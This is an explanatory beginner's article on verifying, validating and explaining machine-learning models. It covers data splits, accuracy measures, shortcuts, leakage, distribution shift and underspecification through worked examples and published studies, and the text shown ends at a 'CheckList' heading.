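# Explainable AI for beginners: why machine-learning systems need verification and validation before deployment

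## What do verification, validation and explanation mean for a machine-learning system?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer fits a mathematical function, called a model, to past cases and uses it to make predictions about new ones. Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will default, hospitals to look for disease in scans, and carmakers to recognise pedestrians. A model is part of a larger system, which includes the software that feeds it data, the screen that shows its output, the staff who act on that output and the procedures they follow.

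Engineers verify and validate a system before they release it. Verification means checking that the system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. Both are harder for machine learning than for ordinary software, because nobody writes down the rules that a model follows. Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods meant to partly make up for the lack of written rules by showing people what a model's predictions are based on.

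### How a model learns from past cases

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. It starts with records of old loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower at the time of the application (the features) and the outcome, repaid or defaulted (the label). The developers then choose a form for the function. A common choice in lending is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An invented model with three features might compute a score z:

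z = −3 + 0.04 × (debt as a percentage of yearly income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

The probability of default is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For an applicant whose debts equal 50% of income, with one missed payment and two years in the job, z is −3 + 2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.4, and the probability is about 40%. The bank still has to decide whether to lend. If it refuses everyone above 30%, this applicant gets no loan.

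Training is the search for the weights. The program begins with arbitrary weights, predicts a probability of default p for every old loan, and compares each prediction with the label. The penalty for error is −ln(p) for a loan that defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one that the borrower repaid. If a borrower defaulted, the penalty is 0.22 for a prediction of 80% and 2.30 for a prediction of 10%, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The program averages the penalty over all the loans, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes the changes and repeats the process. It stops when the average no longer falls by much. A missed payment gets a weight of 0.8 because that value fits the old loans, not because anyone chose it.

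Models that analyze scans or camera images learn in broadly the same way, but they have millions of weights or more, arranged in layers. A single weight usually has no meaning that a person could name.

### Training, tuning and test sets

A flexible enough model can come close to memorising its training data. It will then score very well on the loans it was trained on and badly on new ones, which developers call overfitting. To detect this, they divide the records before training. A lender with 1,000 old loans might use 600 as a training set, 200 as a tuning set and 200 as a test set. The computer uses the training set to fit the weights.

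Developers use the tuning set to choose between versions of the model. They make many decisions that training does not settle, such as which features to include, how complex the function should be and when to stop training. They train a version for each option and keep the one that does best on the tuning set.

This choice makes the tuning set an unreliable measure of quality. If twenty versions would all be right 85% of the time in the long run, their scores on 200 loans will scatter around 85% by luck, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will typically score close to 90%. The developers would pick that version and overestimate its accuracy by about five percentage points. The test set gives a fair estimate because the developers did not use it to fit the versions or choose between them. If they look at the test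 score, adjust the model and test again, the test set becomes a second tuning set and no longer gives a fair estimate.

A random split is also limited because all 1,000 loans come from the same bank, and probably from the same few years. A good test score is therefore evidence only about similar loans. An external test is more demanding because it uses data from a place, period or population that supplied none of the training data.

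### Verification and validation

Quality assurance is older than machine learning, and its vocabulary comes from ordinary software. The glossary in *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines it as all the planned and systematic actions needed for adequate confidence that a product reaches a set level of quality. A quality-assurance team starts with the written requirements. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983), Barry Boehm, then an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, warned that testing is impossible without good requirements, "because there is nothing to test against". He gave pairs of bad and good requirements. "Real-time response to status queries" is bad because two people can disagree about whether the system provides it. The good version sets a limit of 2 seconds, 10 seconds or 2 minutes, depending on the type of query. Boehm also argued for checking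 early, because designers make most errors before anyone writes code, and an error costs more to correct the later it is found.

The V-model, a widely taught scheme, pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. In the version that *VReAct* (2026) describes, unit tests check the smallest parts against the detailed design, integration tests check the connections between parts against the architecture, and acceptance tests check the whole system against the requirements. For loan software, a unit test might check that one function computes monthly interest correctly. An integration test would check that the application form passes the right income figure to the credit check. In an acceptance test, the bank's own staff would run realistic applications from start to finish. Teaching notes from Brigham Young University (BYU) add prototypes, usability testing and trial releases to users,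 to learn whether customers want the product.

In 1984, Boehm summarized the field in two questions, which *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) repeats. Verification means checking whether we are "building the product right", and validation means checking whether we are "building the right product". A product can pass one and fail the other. For example, loan software may compute every figure exactly as specified and still be useless to a branch whose customers are mostly self-employed, if the specification assumed monthly pay slips.

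Some engineers find the two questions too broad. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) cites work that separates checks on the requirements from checks on the finished system. This distinction matters for machine learning because a system can meet a clear, testable requirement that was the wrong one to set.

Much of a machine-learning system is ordinary software and can be tested in the ordinary way. The team can verify that the loan system answers within two seconds, rejects an application with no income figure, and converts currencies correctly before the data reaches the model. The model itself is different because its developers have no specification that lists which applicants will default, which is why they need a model. Without that specification, they cannot use formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated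 property, to show that its predictions are correct, although they may be able to prove narrower properties, such as that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. A requirement on the predictions therefore has to be statistical, meaning that the model must reach a certain score on a certain kind of data. Verification can establish that the model reached the score, while validation examines whether the team chose the right score and the right data.

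Correcting an error found in testing also works differently for a machine-learning system. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a wrong answer to a faulty line and fix it. A model's wrong prediction comes from all its weights together, and retraining the model to remove the error may also change predictions that were right.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Model developers use the word "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is usually the data they use to tune a model, and many of them use "validating" to mean scoring versions of the model during development. A quality-assurance engineer who hears that a model "has passed validation" may take this as evidence that it is fit for use, when it has only scored better than the other versions.

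The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this clash in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency notes that the AI community often uses "validation" for data curation or model tuning. The FDA's own definition, from the federal rules on device quality, requires objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The agency asks manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning when they apply to sell a device. It puts those activities under "development" and reserves "test data" for verification and validation. It also asks manufacturers to show how they keep test data separate from development, and says this data should generally come from different clinical sites.

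The guidance is non-binding and was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finalising it among its top priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA set 2 February 2026 as the date for replacing most of the quality rules behind the definition with ISO 13485, an international standard whose requirements it considers substantially similar overall.

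The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, instead uses "validation data" as developers do, to mean data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings, partly to prevent overfitting. "Testing data" is for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. A company that sells the same diagnostic software in both markets may therefore have to call data from the same patients "validation data" in Europe and "tuning data" in the United States.

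Other fields have the same confusion. In nuclear engineering, validation means checking how accurately a model represents real physics, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) notes that the testing data, not the "validation data", serves this purpose. When a vendor says it validated a model on 10,000 patients, it is useful to ask whether the vendor also used those patients' data to choose the model.

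### Measuring how well a model performs

For example, a model might screen 1,000 patients for a disease that 5% of them have. It labels each patient "ill" or "healthy", and the hospital later learns which patients had the disease.

| | Model answers "ill" | Model answers "healthy" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient is ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Patient is healthy | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

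Four common measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears: 855 of 950, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%.

About seven in ten of the model's alarms are false, even with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces more alarms than an 80% success rate among the ill. Accuracy does not reflect this problem. A program that always answered "healthy" would miss every case of the disease, yet it would be right 950 times out of 1,000, which is more than five percentage points better than the model. A hospital that required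 an accuracy of at least 90% would have to reject the model and accept the useless program.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the patients, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same model would give 160 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so two-thirds of its alarms would be true. In a general population where 1% have it, the model would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones per 1,000 people, a predictive value of about 7%. A buyer can infer little about one setting from a figure measured in another without knowing how common the disease was in each.

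Most models output a probability, and the user sets the threshold that turns it into an answer. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity generally rises as specificity falls. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

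A small lending example can be calculated by hand. Two borrowers who defaulted had scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three who repaid had scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The defaulter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. If a software fault halved every predicted probability of default, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a bank that relied on the probabilities would set aside half the money it needs for losses. AUC also does not depend on how common the disease or the default is, so a hospital cannot work out from it how many of its alarms will be false.

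### Kinds of explanation

All of these measures show how often a model is right, but not why. A model can be right because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no reliable link to it. The FDA's draft mentions one such feature, a ruler that appears beside the diseased cases in skin-cancer photographs. Explanations are supposed to help people notice these shortcuts.

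Some models, called interpretable models, need no separate explanation because a person can read them. The three-feature loan formula is one, and so is a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. For the applicant with the 40% risk, debt added 2.0 to the formula's score, the missed payment added 0.8, and two years in the job subtracted 0.2. Numbers like these, one per feature, are called attributions.

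The formula also shows what would have changed the decision. With no missed payment, the probability would have been 23%, under the bank's limit of 30%. Cutting debts from 50% to 38% of income would also have been enough. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Which change is smallest here depends on how one compares a missed payment with a twelve-point difference in the ratio of debt to income.

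Interpretability is a matter of degree. A logistic regression with 500 overlapping features has the same form as one with three, but few people could explain how the larger model reaches its predictions.

For a model with millions of weights, developers use post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training. An explanation may be a list of attributions, a counterfactual, or a heatmap that colours the parts of a scan that mattered most to the prediction. Unlike the loan formula, which is its own explanation, a post hoc explanation simplifies a calculation that nobody can follow in full, and it may be wrong. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches the model's actual calculation.

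Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example by ranking the features by their average influence. In the loan formula, the weights are the same for everyone, so the local explanation follows easily from the global one. In more flexible models, a feature's influence can vary between applicants. A decision tree might use missed payments only when debts exceed 40% of income. Missed payments could then rank second in the global explanation but play no part in the refusal of an applicant with low debts. A refused applicant needs the local explanation, while the bank's risk team, which has to decide whether to release the model, also needs the global one, because a few sensible-looking cases may not be typical.

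Both sorts of explanation describe the model, but people easily mistake them for descriptions of the world. The loan formula gives a lower risk to people who have been in their jobs for longer, but this doesn't show that staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay. Long service may be more common among older borrowers with savings, and the formula would look the same either way.

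## Why can a model pass its tests and fail in use?

A model can score well in testing for reasons that no longer hold after release, even if its code is correct. Its faults can also go unnoticed because testers often have no right answer to compare its output with. Faults in ordinary software tend to be easier to notice because testers can usually work out the right answer, and a serious fault often stops the program.

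### How testing a model differs from testing ordinary software

To test an interest calculator, a programmer enters a loan of $10,000 at 5% a year and checks that the program returns $500. The source of the expected answer, here simple arithmetic, is called a test oracle. A bank testing a model that predicts loan defaults has no such source for today's applicants. The bank will learn which borrowers defaulted only after some years, and it will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the "oracle problem" as a situation in which verifying a test result is extremely difficult or impossible.

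The problem is older than machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs in 1982. One partial remedy is a pseudo-oracle, in which testers run several programs written for the same purpose on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. Another is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, brightening an X-ray slightly should not change the diagnosis. These checks can reveal a fault without anyone knowing the right answer, but they cannot show that an answer is right, because two models trained on the same data may make the same mistake. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a central challenge for machine-learning components.

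Developers therefore rely on old cases with known outcomes. Even in these cases, a single unexpected output is not necessarily a bug, because a model that meets a requirement of 90% accuracy may still get 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong, as *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) points out. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), which draws on the experiences of more than 4,758 practitioners, reports that they also find it difficult to decide what accuracy to require.

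Coding faults can also stay hidden. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer whose model for predicting match results always reported zero error and 100% accuracy. The developer had used a function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This model produced only one score, so the probability was always 1 and the error, calculated as −ln(1), was always 0. The program ran without an error message. A perfect score at least looks suspicious, but if a fault had lowered accuracy from 90% to 86%, the developer might have concluded that the task was hard.

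Correct code is not enough, because a model can also fail through shortcuts, leakage, distribution shift or underspecification.

### Shortcuts

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B 2% do. A model has learned only to recognise which hospital took the image, perhaps from a label in the corner, and nothing about lungs. It predicts a 30% risk for every patient at A and a 2% risk for every patient at B. Its AUC comes from pairing every ill patient with every healthy one, as in the lending example, and counting ties as half.

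| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | 294,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | 105,000 |
| B | B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | 9,800 |
| B | A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 537,600 | 408,800 |

The AUC is 408,800 / 537,600, or about 0.76, so the model could appear moderately useful. Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Testing on a random fifth of the images would not reveal this, because that fifth would contain the same two hospitals with roughly the same pneumonia rates.

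Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this effect in 158,323 real X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained a model on Mount Sinai and NIH patients combined, then tested it on other patients from those two places and, as an external test, on the Indiana images.

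| Test images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana (external test) | 0.815 |

Ranking the pooled patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. The model did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, so its performance did not collapse at a new site. Its pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading because part of it probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. A separate model identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right gave strong clues, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

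The researchers also tested whether the shortcut makes a model worse at detecting pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 on the Indiana data. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 while the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This suggests that the shortcut does make the model worse, although the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the two Indiana confidence intervals overlap.

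Building a model for a single hospital might not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, inpatient wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and a model could tell every time which of the two an image came from. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards.

Researchers later found shortcuts in models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and some have since planted shortcuts on purpose to study them. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used breast MRI scans from scanners with a magnetic field of either 1.5 or 3 tesla, whose images people cannot tell apart by eye. The researchers trained two types of model to identify which image slices contained a tumour. When they divided patients at random, with 400 in the training set, accuracy was about 0.75 on the tuning set and about 0.8 on the test set. They then selected new training and tuning data in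 which every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Accuracy on the tuning set rose to 0.99. On a test set of randomly chosen patients, where the scanner gave no such clue, it was 0.52 for one type of model and 0.55 for the other.

The random split worked well in this experiment because tumours were not linked to particular scanners in the full collection of scans. They could be linked in a clinic's own records if the clinic sent suspected cancers to one machine and routine patients to another. A random split would then copy that pattern into the training, tuning and test sets, and the test score would be as misleading as the 0.99. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that test data often share such patterns with the training data.

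Models do not learn every available shortcut. When Won and colleagues linked tumours to the patient's ethnicity or type of surgery in the same way, test accuracy stayed above 0.7. This may be because large models tend to learn whichever predictive feature is easiest to fit, a tendency Delzer and Bender call simplicity bias.

An external test can miss a shortcut that is present in every hospital's data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then score well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

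### Leakage

Leakage occurs when developers collect, prepare or divide their data in a way that gives a model clues to the answers that it will not have in use. For example, a lender might replace each borrower's postcode with the default rate among borrowers who live there, a technique called target encoding. If the lender calculates these rates before setting the test loans aside, each test borrower's own outcome is included in the rate for their postcode, and makes up half of it if only two borrowers live there.

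Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Several come from overlap between the training and test sets, such as duplicate records or images of the same patient in both. Another type occurs when the model is given a feature it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. Leakage can also come from an unrepresentative test set, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

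The two researchers collected 22 papers in which specialists had documented such errors in their own fields. Together, these papers covered 294 affected studies in 17 fields. By May 2024, the researchers' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These totals do not show what share of all research has leakage, because the researchers searched for papers that reported errors. They regard 294 as a lower bound because most of the specialists read only the published articles, not the code.

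Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. They found 12 papers with complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of these papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

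Later experiments have measured how much leakage inflates a score. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added five kinds of leakage to tables of data. Target encoding before the split raised the AUC by 2.4 percentage points on average, choosing features before the split raised it by 1.9 points, and duplicate records raised it by 1.5 points. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) covers 2,047 datasets and estimates that choosing between versions of a model by their test scores inflates the score by about 4 points.

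The inflation can be far larger when each patient supplies many records. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment that split the same dataset of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when researchers assigned individual image slices to the training and test sets, and 66% when they kept all of a patient's slices in the same set. Slices of one brain resemble each other, so when a patient's slices were in both sets, the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease.

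Leakage is also associated with higher reported accuracy in published studies. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without it, although the studies differed in other ways too. Leakage may be less common elsewhere. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, but its ratings depend on what the studies reported about their own methods.

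### Distribution shift

A model without shortcuts or leakage can still fail if the cases it is used on differ from those in its training data. Suppose the loan formula from the previous section, which adds 0.04 to the risk score for each percentage point of debt, was fitted to loans from years of low interest rates. If rates double, the same debt costs borrowers more each month and more of them default, but the weight stays at 0.04. The formula was accurate for the earlier loans but now underestimates the risk.

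In this example, the relation between debt and default changed. The inputs can also shift, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, and so can the frequency of the outcome. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test set so that the pooled model caught 95% of the cases. About 28% of its alarms were correct in the pooled test, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. Pneumonia was about ten times as rare in the Indiana images, which explains much of the fall. The model also cleared only 23% of the patients without pneumonia in Indiana, compared with 71% in the pooled test.

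Old or narrow training data make a shift more likely. According to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71% of the diabetes-prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on the same 768 records, which came from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. The paper cites AUC drops of 0.06 to 0.11 when models trained on data this specific to one period and group are used on real-world populations.

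A shift in the data does not always lower a model's score. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on carelessly labelled images might do better on an external set that a physician had selected as clear examples. A good external result may therefore mean only that the new cases were easier.

Researchers draw the boundaries between these mechanisms differently. Kapoor and Narayanan count the pneumonia result as a form of leakage, because the test images came from a narrower population than the one the claims covered. Delzer and Bender cite the same study as an example of shortcut learning.

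### Underspecification

Sometimes several different models fit the training data, and the test set doesn't show which of them will work elsewhere. Early epidemic forecasts are a simple example. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the early counts show a growth rate of 0.3, they fit both β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD), which is about 23% for the first pair and 40% for the second.

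D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use a similar epidemic example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, then show the same effect in large image models. They trained 50 models to name the objects in photographs. The models had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on distorted copies.

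| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Distribution shift causes the fall in average accuracy. The last column shows underspecification. The 50 models scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A model's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. The distortions were at their most severe setting, so the models would probably differ less on everyday images. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the scores varied about twice as much as on ordinary photographs.

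The same study included ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which again differed only in the seed. Their training images came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, their AUCs varied more than on the standard test set, and the researchers calculated a 0.7% probability that so large a difference would arise by chance. For two of the models, predicted probabilities matched observed disease rates almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but not equally well on the new one. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could have received a better or a worse model depending on the arbitrary choice of seed.

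Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of closely related genetic variants. All did about equally well on the mainly British population that supplied the training data. A model's performance on that population correlated only weakly (0.135) with its performance on people from other backgrounds.

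Developers can't solve this by keeping the seed with the best test score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* estimates that this practice inflates the AUC by about 4.5 percentage points. Developers need data on which the candidate models behave differently, such as images from the fifth camera, but this data may be scarce. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between versions of a model became unreliable when the tuning set held few examples of the rarer groups.

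### Do developers test models less than ordinary software?

The available studies suggest that some machine-learning projects test less of their code than other software projects do, but most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, not from banks, hospitals or carmakers. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct comparison, an earlier study by the same researchers of 93 machine-learning projects and 92 others. They measured test coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Coverage was lower in some of the machine-learning projects, particularly the medium-sized ones.

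In 2025 the team surveyed 155 practitioners about the reasons. The practitioners mentioned random variation between runs, dependence on large amounts of data, and the cost of computing. Even so, 63% preferred test coverage of at least 70%, while 20% accepted between 50% and 70%.

Wang and colleagues report that 68% of 9,129 open-source projects using deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image models, had no unit tests. However, many of these projects accompany research papers, and their developers may never have meant anyone to rely on the code. The study also did not compare these projects with ordinary software, so it cannot show that machine-learning developers test less than others.

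Tests could run 100% of a project's code, and the project could still release a model that only recognises hospitals. Two studies examined what such tests check. In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) identified 17 properties tested in 11 open-source projects, including correctness, consistency, robustness and fairness. Only 20% to 30% of these were tested often, and fairness was not among them. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai and Shin (2026) found that checks in 157 projects for AI agents concentrated on basic functions and on limiting high-risk actions.

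Lack of training may be part of the reason. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports a small survey of 22 people, in which just over half either did not know the standard quality attributes of software or had only read about them. More people seem to be aware that test data has limits. Many of the practitioners covered by *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* recognise a need to test models in live use as well, because stored test data may not represent later cases.

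## What does testing on varied data involve, and how much is enough?

Testing on varied data means scoring a model on cases that differ from its training data in ways that matter in real use, such as records from a later year or another hospital, or text with a misspelt word. No single test catches every kind of fault, so a team runs several, starting with checks on the data itself.

### Data checks

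A score means little if the test data are wrong. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists questions to ask about any table of records. How are missing values coded? Do any values fall outside the permitted range? Do related columns agree, or does a loan's end date come before its start date? Do the training and test samples use the same codes? Without these checks, a lender whose old records use −999 for "income unknown" might train its model to treat −999 as an actual income.

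Labels need checking too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, so a perfect model would score no more than 96.7% on average. Software can find some bad labels by flagging those that differ from a trained model's confident predictions. But if the people labelling the data made the same mistake consistently, the model learns the mistake and the software can miss it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a manual review of a widely used collection of scanned documents, which took seven people about two years. Reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages, while the software put the error rate at 2% to 6% and caught less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

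The team also looks for test cases that have copies in the training data. Software finds exact copies easily, but to find resized or recompressed ones it has to compare how the images look. Only patient records can reveal two different images of the same person, as *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* points out. The team checks even when the publisher says a collection has no duplicates, because that claim can be wrong. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports a check of one such collection of brain scans. A first search found related training images for 757 of the 1,600 test images. A second search, which also recognised mirrored and rotated copies, raised the number to 1,269, or 79%.

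Copies don't always inflate the score. In a test of software for oral health screening, 17% of the test images had near-duplicates in the training data, but removing them only changed the score from 0.771 to 0.772, according to *From benchmark to user*. In a set of ear photographs from Chile, 52% of the test images had near-duplicates, and models did significantly better on those than on the rest (*Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*). The simplest way to check whether copies are inflating a score is to remove them and score the model again.

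### The untouched test set

The team then scores the finished model on the test set, to catch overfitting and lucky results in tuning. Published studies often don't make clear whether the researchers kept this set untouched. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference. Only 47% explicitly reported an untouched test set, and 37% were unclear about it. Among 89 papers from the 2025 conference, 74% were unclear.

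An untouched test set can still give a misleading overall score if its mix of cases differs from the mix the model meets in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy for a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their cat and dog accuracies four to three.

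### Out-of-time and external tests

For an out-of-time test, a bank might train a model on loans from 2019 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. This imitates real use, where every new case is more recent than the training data. It can also reveal a distribution shift that a random split would hide by mixing the years. The bank must wait for the 2023 borrowers to repay or default before it can complete the test.

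An external test can catch shortcuts that work only at the original site, such as the hospital markings in the pneumonia study. The team should score the model at the threshold that users will apply, because AUC can stay the same while the number of errors changes. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested software that finds cars in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software rejects detections whose uncertainty score is too high. Patel and Jung used clear-weather data to choose a threshold that kept the average share of wrong detections among those accepted below 10%. On test data, the share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The AUC, which here measures how well the uncertainty score separates wrong detections from correct ones, did not reveal this increase, since it was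 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain. The rainy recordings also came from different locations, so rain may not have caused the increase.

### Subgroup scores

A model can score well on average and still do badly on one group of cases. Reinke and colleagues analyzed seven programs that outline surgical instruments in video, scoring from 0 to 1 how well each outline matched the true one. The overall scores looked stable. But instruments crossed in about 12% of the frames, and a surgeon may need help most in those frames. There, the median score was 0.34 lower, and one program's score was 0.52 lower.

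Teams choose subgroups by factors that could plausibly affect the model's performance, such as a patient's age, the make of the scanner, the branch that took the loan application or the time of day. Combinations matter too, because a model may perform well on older patients and on images from an old scanner, but not on images of older patients from that scanner.

### Perturbed inputs and metamorphic tests

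Testers can also make new cases by altering old ones. They might blur a scan, misspell a word or delete a field from a form, then measure how far accuracy falls. These tests catch models that depend on unusually clean data. They can also reveal differences between models that perform equally well on ordinary cases, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their distorted photographs.

Metamorphic relations extend this idea to cases without a known answer. They state how the output should respond to a change in the input. For the loan model, one extra missed payment must raise the predicted risk. Converting an applicant's income and debts from dollars to euros must leave the prediction unchanged, because the ratio of debt to income is the same. A bank can run both tests on today's applicants, years before it learns who will default. *MTTM* (2023) reports that researchers have tested driving software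 in a similar way, by generating driving scenes in different weather and checking that the output stayed consistent.

Small, specific relations may work better than broad ones. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) cites an evaluation on nine applications in which relations for single functions were 170% more effective than relations for the whole program.

A test can raise a false alarm if testers are wrong about how a change to the input should affect the output. For example, if they brighten an X-ray until a faint shadow disappears, the diagnosis may rightly change. A model that ignores its input and gives every applicant a risk of 10% will pass every test that requires the output to stay the same, so testers also need tests in which the prediction must change.

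### CheckList

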